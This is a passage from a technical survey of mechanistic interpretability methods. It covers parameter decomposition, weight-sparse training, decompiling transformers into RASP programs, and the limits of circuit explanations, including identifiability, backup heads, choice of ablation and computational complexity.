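$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2),$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the output with only the parts in $S$ switched on. The combined set explains both inputs, so one can add a third input, then a whole type of task, and in principle carry on until the explanation covers the network.

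The argument is sound if the decomposed model is robust, and so far it is only partly robust. After 20 steps of adversarial search, its predictions differ from the original model's by a KL divergence (a standard measure of distance between probability distributions) of 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence is 40, which means the output is ruined. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can combine faint noise from many idle parts into a large disturbance, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

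In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. Researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction when everything else is removed, and found six. Four carry the idea of a woman from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and promote a pronoun. Together they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary was allowed to partly restore the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. The six parts form a real route through the network, but they leave out whatever suppresses the competing predictions.

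An arrow in their graphs shows how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but nobody can compute the model's output from the arrows. The method for grouping parts into larger mechanisms also compares only parts active at the same token, so it could miss that the query and key parts of an induction head belong together, since they work at different tokens.

### Induction heads and a larger model

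An earlier version of the method, without the adversary, recovered an induction circuit. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. Every input contained a marker token twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network had to output the token that had followed the first marker. The decomposition needed only one part for each query and key matrix and one for the first layer's value matrix. Almost all of these parts were active exactly where the induction account predicts, with the token after the first marker attending to that marker and the final marker then attending to that token.

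The second layer's value matrix needed 11 parts, about five of them active at a time, because it must carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. This decomposition is the clearest reported case of parameter decomposition recovering an interpreter, though a tiny one. The parts encode the rule "find what followed the marker and copy it", while the token to copy depends on the input. Since the repeated token is always the marker, a single pair of parts is enough for the matching step. A head that must match any repeated token would need far more parts.

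Christensen and Smith also applied the method to two sentences in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They found parts that link Kobe Bryant to basketball and Tiger Woods to golf, and suppressing them made the model less likely to name the right sport. These associations are stored in the weights, so a decomposition can recover them without a prompt.

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues extended parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, but they decomposed only one matrix, an attention output matrix in a middle layer. Their method learns a sparse code for the model's activations, and each entry of the code switches one rank-one part on or off. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so it does not need to backpropagate from the model's final prediction through the later layers.

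A language model tested whether the parts make sense by trying to pick the odd one out of five snippets of text, four of which activated the same part. It succeeded 57 percent of the time for the new method and 22 percent for VPD, compared with 20 percent for guessing. VPD also did badly on a middle layer of another model, Gemma-2-2B. These results suggest that scaling VPD up will take more than computing power. They don't show that it would fail on the whole of Qwen, since Bushnaq and colleagues had used it on all of a small model's matrices together.

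Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination because it had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. The argument for combining explanations of single inputs depends on that requirement, so it doesn't apply to their parts without a separate test.

They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. In one known induction head, they found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names, and removing both suppressed the head's induction pattern. They consider it a shortcoming that the key part means "after a name" rather than something as specific as "after John". A general part is useful to someone looking for the interpreter, but this one can't be the full account because it doesn't explain how the head picks the right name when there are several.

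None of these researchers decomposed a network while it followed a written program or a list of labelled examples, so what they would find has to be inferred. On the *foo* and *bar* prompt, a good decomposition should return the parts that store, match and copy labels, which are pieces of the interpreter. Swapping the two labels should leave the matching parts unchanged and change what passes through the copying parts. One would still have to look at the activations to learn that complaints go with *bar*. The bracket example is easier only because angle brackets are common enough in the training text for the model to have parts devoted to them, which is probably not true of an invented label.

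### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains transformers that are easier to interpret than ordinary ones by forcing most weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so that each component connects to only a few others. Circuits for the paper's test tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely reduced performance on that task.

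Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, according to *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A sparse model is also a different network from the one people use. To connect the two, the sparse-training project trained linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. Researchers can use a bridge to combine layers from both models, but matching activations don't prove that the two models compute them in the same way.

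Yan and colleagues try to get the benefit without the retraining. They approximate a trained matrix as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one part that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. They did this for single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and for all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, where they had to fine-tune the remaining nonzero numbers. One version computes the parts from the weights alone, but choosing which parts belong to a task still requires running the model on that task. In their tests, the original form of VPD did not approximate an individual matrix closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. Cao and colleagues had the same kind of trouble.

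The small circuits may be incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that any method that finds a circuit by switching components off, without an adversary to test the choice, can produce something like the six-part account of "her". They think this applies to much of the literature on circuits. They did not test weight-sparse models, so extending the warning to those models is an inference. The task fails without the circuit, but this doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because removing a part of the six-part circuit also changed the model's answer. A useful test would be to let an adversary partly restore the components outside a sparse circuit and see whether the behavior survives. Sparse models may well do better on this test, since competing routes have fewer connections available.

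Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights. They set one weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the transformer's predictions change most, and have a language model write short Python functions that pick out such places. They then test whether the best function also works on text that the language model has not seen.

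Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it only where the function returns "true" reduces the increase to 0.002, that recovers 80 percent of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little, say 10 percent. A function passes if restoring the weight where it returns "true" recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, restoring the weight elsewhere recovers at most 25 percent, and the function returns "true" on no more than half of the text. One weight whose function passed matters around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

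On the strictest version of the test, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6 percent in another passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful, but the method currently recovers neither the interpreter nor the program. It describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The researchers also sampled only MLP weights, whereas the known mechanisms for reading a program from the prompt depend heavily on attention.

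A sparse circuit can be part of the interpreter. One example is the circuit that binds the name "current" to its value, because the same attention heads should work for other names. We can only guess whether sparse training would reveal a complete interpreter, with something like a program counter and a set of instructions.

### Turning weights into code

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates transformers into programs written in a variant of RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. "Select" scores earlier positions, "aggregate" averages what those positions contain, and a third type of operation transforms each position separately, like an MLP. The variables hold tokens and positions, so a person can read them without decoding directions in the residual stream.

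The translation is exact if normalisation behaves like a fixed linear step, but it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For a network with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full program would have 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues build the program layer by layer, removing whatever makes little difference to the answers as they go and replacing learned matrices with simple rules where they can. This reduced the program to three lines. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56.

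They trained other small networks to copy a string with no repeated tokens. The extracted program is the induction circuit, apart from its special treatment of the start and the end. The rule "one position earlier" replaces the learned matrix for the first "select", and the rule "same token" replaces the matrix for the second. They did not specify the circuit in advance.

Extraction counted as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of random inputs. The researchers trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On all eight algorithmic tasks where some network worked on the longer inputs, they could turn that network into a short program, and they could do the same for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by fixed rules. They never extracted a short program from a network that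 failed on longer inputs. That fits the idea that such networks rely on a patchwork of shortcuts, although extraction can also fail for technical reasons, such as normalisation not being close enough to linear.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, make extraction easier by changing the network's architecture. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers instead of a residual stream, and each layer adds new entries without altering the old ones. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. These choices start soft, so that gradient descent can adjust them, and harden during training. Afterwards, the researchers test whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They search for a formula that describes each MLP, then combine the pieces into a Python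 program. In one example, the program computes whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1.

Both projects trained each network on a single task. A network trained only to sort has its whole algorithm in its weights, so the extracted code describes it fully. Applied to an interpreter, Huang and colleagues' method should in principle return the interpreter's source code, and the program would remain an input to that code. Neither project tried this. The MicroPy network would be a natural candidate because it handles runs far longer than those it was trained on, but it has ten layers, and the full translation grows exponentially with depth. A match on 90 percent of inputs would also be a poor standard for an interpreter, because one wrong step can make every later step wrong.

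The Discrete Transformer seems less suited to the job because variable binding requires matching a name to its earlier occurrence, and neither of the two attention patterns that Zhang and colleagues test for does this. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole ordinary language model reduces to a simple program, because its training text is so varied. But they consider it plausible that a model contains small programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as the best-known case.

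### Context as a temporary weight change

All of these methods take the weights as fixed and keep the prompt as a separate input. Another form of partial evaluation moves the prompt into the weights instead. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that this is always possible for an attention layer followed by an MLP.

Let $A$ be the attention layer's output at the query token when the context is missing, and $A + \Delta A$ its output when the context is there. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$. Removing the context and adding

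$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\Delta A)\,A^\top}{\lVert A\rVert^2}$$

to $W$ gives the same result, because

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A = WA + W\,\Delta A\,\frac{A^\top A}{\lVert A\rVert^2} = W(A + \Delta A).$$

$\Delta W$ has rank one and is the smallest change that has this effect. The formula is for a block without a residual stream. If the block has one, the context also adds a vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks, again with rank-one changes, and leaves models trained on language for future work.

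For a two-dimensional example, let $W$ double the first number and keep the second, and suppose the context adds $\Delta A = (0, 2)$. For a query with $A = (1, 0)$, the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The changed matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$. The original $W$ gives the same result for $(1, 2)$, the attention output with the context present.

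Now take a second query with $A = (0, 1)$, and let the context again add $(0, 2)$. The right output is $W(0,3) = (0, 3)$. But the matrix made for the earlier query turns $(0, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, exactly as if there were no context. The second query needs a change of its own:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The context did the same thing in both cases, yet the two weight changes have nothing in common. Each acts only on the component of its input along its own $A$. A program should be one object that works for every input, but this formula produces a new matrix for each query. Computing $\Delta A$ also requires running the attention layer with the context present, so the matrix restates an effect already computed.

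Dherin and colleagues state that the network never carries out this weight change, and that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even untrained ones. They show that adding the context one token at a time can be written as a series of gradient steps, but point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything from its prompt. It also does not, in general, recover the interpreter or the program.

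Linear attention, which has no softmax, is the exception. It combines the examples into one matrix that doesn't depend on the query, as in the work on in-context gradient descent, and that matrix can serve as the inferred program. Dherin and colleagues show that, with suitable weights and examples of a linear rule, the whole weight change again amounts to one gradient step.

They also try to compress prompts by replacing the changes for different queries with one fixed "thought patch". It would be useful to measure how well a single patch works on new queries in a language model. If one small matrix could replace a long list of examples on every new input, it would come close to being the inferred program, though researchers would still have to interpret its numbers.

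## How far a circuit explanation can be trusted

Suppose researchers study a network that runs the toy language of D ("double") and T ("add 3"), and report that certain heads carry a running value from one instruction to the next. Their explanation isn't faithful if the network doesn't work that way on the programs they studied. The evidence doesn't identify their explanation if another one fits it equally well. The explanation lacks coverage if, for example, it holds for programs of four instructions but not for programs of ten.

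An explanation can meet one of these demands but not another. For example, a complete record of the network's activations on the programs studied is perfectly faithful for those programs but does not cover any others.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability, meaning whether only one explanation fits, on a network small enough to try every possible circuit. It was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations.

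They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that implements it. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". They counted a placement as perfect if changing the chosen neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm, so this demanding causal test supported two incompatible accounts of the steps the network takes.

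Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, but it stopped falling at about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for networks that run programs, because they use the same weights for many programs, but the networks tested learned a fixed set of gates and took no program as input.

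*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how such ties arise and how to break one. Two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone explains every output, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which the explanation using only B can't account for. Doing the same to B rules out the one using only A. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit.

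Pretrained models can also have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such circuits can have little overlap, because different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same output. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives inside groups of 12 neurons. One question had the answer "Scar", which the model had to reach by way of Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*. Replacing the group's activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is made the model answer "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activations of four neurons was enough. Yavuz repeated this for other two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the whole group switched the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch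 it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues themselves consider, is that an explanation needs only to be useful. If it predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations do so equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that complex systems have no single correct division into parts. Biologists, for example, describe organs, cells or molecules, depending on their question.

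Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models copying a token from an earlier sequence, as induction heads do. They repeated the search with tokens of different frequencies and got 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with only one kind of token also helped the models copy the others. In all but the smallest model, a core set of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

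To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant "copy what followed this token earlier in the prompt", and the other meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised table". On this task, the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. The control matters for interpreters because it distinguishes between answers that come from the prompt and answers stored in the weights.

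When more than one circuit explanation fits a model's behavior, the choice between them matters if they disagree about something people need to know. It doesn't matter much if they name different sets of attention heads that both find an earlier token and copy the token after it. But if they describe different algorithms, they may disagree on the next program even though they agree on every program tested so far.

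### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Researchers often support a claim about an attention head by showing that ablating it harms performance on a task, that a probe can read the relevant information from it, and that putting back its original activation restores performance. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a harder test. If a head's activation holds the instruction "add", copying that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

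In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads reduced performance by 1.875 nats on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage. Copying that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but the corresponding score rose by 1.338 nats when both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was therefore carrying broad information about the prompt rather than the choice of operation. This isn't very surprising for a head in the first layer, which can read little more than the tokens themselves, but heads in later layers also failed the test.

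Quirke ran the full test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task, and no head transferred an operation cleanly. This doesn't prove that the heads carry no reusable operation. As a check, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen, which raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open but never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Transfer from the heads may have failed for the same reason, or because the heads only work in combination. It is safer to conclude that the three usual tests don't establish that a head carries a reusable operation, much as a high induction score doesn't establish that a model needs the head.

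### Backups and the choice of ablation

Ablation can understate how much a component matters. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits, and three heads do much of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

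While the network is intact, a completely dormant backup head looks the same as a useless one. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact network. An explanation that leaves out the backups may describe normal operation well but still give wrong predictions about ablations.

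The size of the compensation is easy to estimate. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so other components must have made up 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many such components were already active and counteracting the head, rather than becoming active in response to its removal, and that removing the head only takes away what they were counteracting.

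One study of models that judge statements true or false treats an ablation as adding some amount of a signal. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 2, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to 0 makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as the false statement normally does, rather than removing its signal. This reverses the neuron's evidence on the true statement and doubles it on the false one.

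When Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose gradually, the contributions of 68 of 81 downstream components changed roughly linearly, with no sign of a backup switching on at some threshold. Of these, 52 opposed the original signal. The linear pattern held only within the normal range of activations. Most of the evidence comes from this one task, though seven heads in GPT-2's name circuit behaved the same way.

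Different ablations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model therefore depends on these neurons, but they hold nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm.

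A component that does the same job for every program will tend to look important when researchers zero it and irrelevant when they patch in its activations from a run on another program. Both results are useful for studying an interpreter, because researchers who only patch could miss part of it.

### Why a head reads where it does

The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out much of the computation in a network that interprets programs. If an attention head fetches the next instruction by matching a counter to an address, the graph shows which instruction the head read but not how it found that instruction.

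Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting the attention score. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, each a direction $f_i$ with a strength $a_i$. The score between positions $t$ and $s$ then becomes a sum over pairs of features,

$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_j,$$

plus terms for whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which features made the head attend to that position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so that they know which scores to examine.

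Given a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The old graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one. The new graph shows that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads, the model offered generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention of the others, which suggests that other heads acted as backups here too.

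Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both kinds of head changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow", as one might guess. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Here the heads make the comparison through where they attend, so a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show it.

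The terms explain a score, but a position's share of attention also depends on the scores of other positions, and researchers still have to look for those effects by hand. On a multiple-choice question, the method found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but errors in the feature description hid how the model computes which answer is correct. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space where queries meet keys into a few readable parts. Either method would help explain an interpreter, but a complete explanation also needs the rule that sets the features.

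### What the complexity results prove

Even with good tests, finding a circuit may take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed MLPs at the level of individual neurons. One problem they studied is finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input. This problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as the satisfiability problem, although it is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it.

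The problem gets harder if the circuit must match the network on all inputs, which is what matters for an interpreter. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that the two agree on every input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem remains hard when the network is shallow or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true, and the proofs can use networks designed to encode difficult puzzles. Trained networks might be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Even so, they write that hardness "should not paralyze efforts". Researchers can use existing satisfiability solvers on the single-input problem, and these often handle large practical cases well. For a small set of suspected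 neurons, researchers can check whether a behaviour survives every possible removal by testing every subset, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons, but a set of 40 would have about a trillion subsets.

A weaker requirement is that a circuit contain at least one neuron it can't do without, though many of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding such a circuit. Common search methods that remove one component at a time produce circuits of roughly this kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how such a search can get stuck. In its example, three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone changes the result, so the search stops at three components, although removing both copies would leave one component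 that gives the same result.

Hadad and colleagues also used verification software to find circuits in standard vision models and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by testing samples failed after tiny changes to the input. The proofs cover only small regions around chosen images, far less than the full range of prompts a language model could receive, but they show that guarantees are possible in practice for some networks.

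### Predicting interventions on new programs

Most circuit studies test an explanation on prompts much like those used to find it. Gao and Gao used fresh batches, which reduces the risk that their heads were chosen by luck but doesn't test whether the explanation holds when the format changes. Their attention formula failed on longer prompts. Yavuz's neuron groups kept their effects when the question was reworded but had much weaker effects on other questions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that rewording a task can change which circuit the model uses, and argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in unlimited ways.

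An explanation of an interpreter has to cover more programs than anyone can study, so it needs a general rule, and the rule should predict what happens when researchers intervene on programs they haven't examined. For the toy language, the test could go like this:

1. Study the network on all 30 programs of one to four instructions.
2. Write down the explanation, including a rule for finding the relevant activation in a program of any length.
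3. Without changing anything, predict the results of interventions on longer programs.
4. Run the interventions and count the correct predictions.

Suppose each prompt gives the input first and then the program. The network could store a running value after each instruction, or it could store a formula $ax + b$ and apply it to the input only at the end. Both methods give the same output for every program, so testing outputs alone cannot show which one the network uses.

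With input 2, the six-instruction program "T D D T T D" produces the running values 5, 10, 20, 23, 26 and 52. The program "D T T" with input 1 gives 8. We can copy the activation after its third instruction into the same place in the longer program, which still has T, T and D to run.

| Account | Copied activation | After T, T and D | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running value | 8 | 11, 14, 28 | 28 |
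| Formula | $2x + 6$ | $2x + 9$, $2x + 12$, $4x + 24$ | 32, since $x = 2$ |
| Table of the 30 programs | No entry | No entry | None |

If both prompts had the same input, a success would support both accounts. With the input 2, for example, the copied running value would be 10, and the answer would be 32 under either account.

A correct explanation must also predict the network's mistakes. Suppose the network executes one instruction per layer and has eight layers. Researchers who say it runs programs of any length are wrong, even if they have described each step perfectly. If they include the limit, they can predict that changing the ninth instruction won't change the answer.

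The score needs a baseline, because many interventions change nothing and always predicting "no effect" would often be right. It should therefore count mainly the cases where competing explanations predict different results. Even after 100 correct predictions on randomly chosen programs, a failure rate of 3 percent is still plausible, because 100 predictions would all be correct about one time in 20 at that rate. If the network had memorised a wrong answer for just one of the million or so programs of twenty instructions, 100 random tests would have about one chance in 10,000 of including that program.
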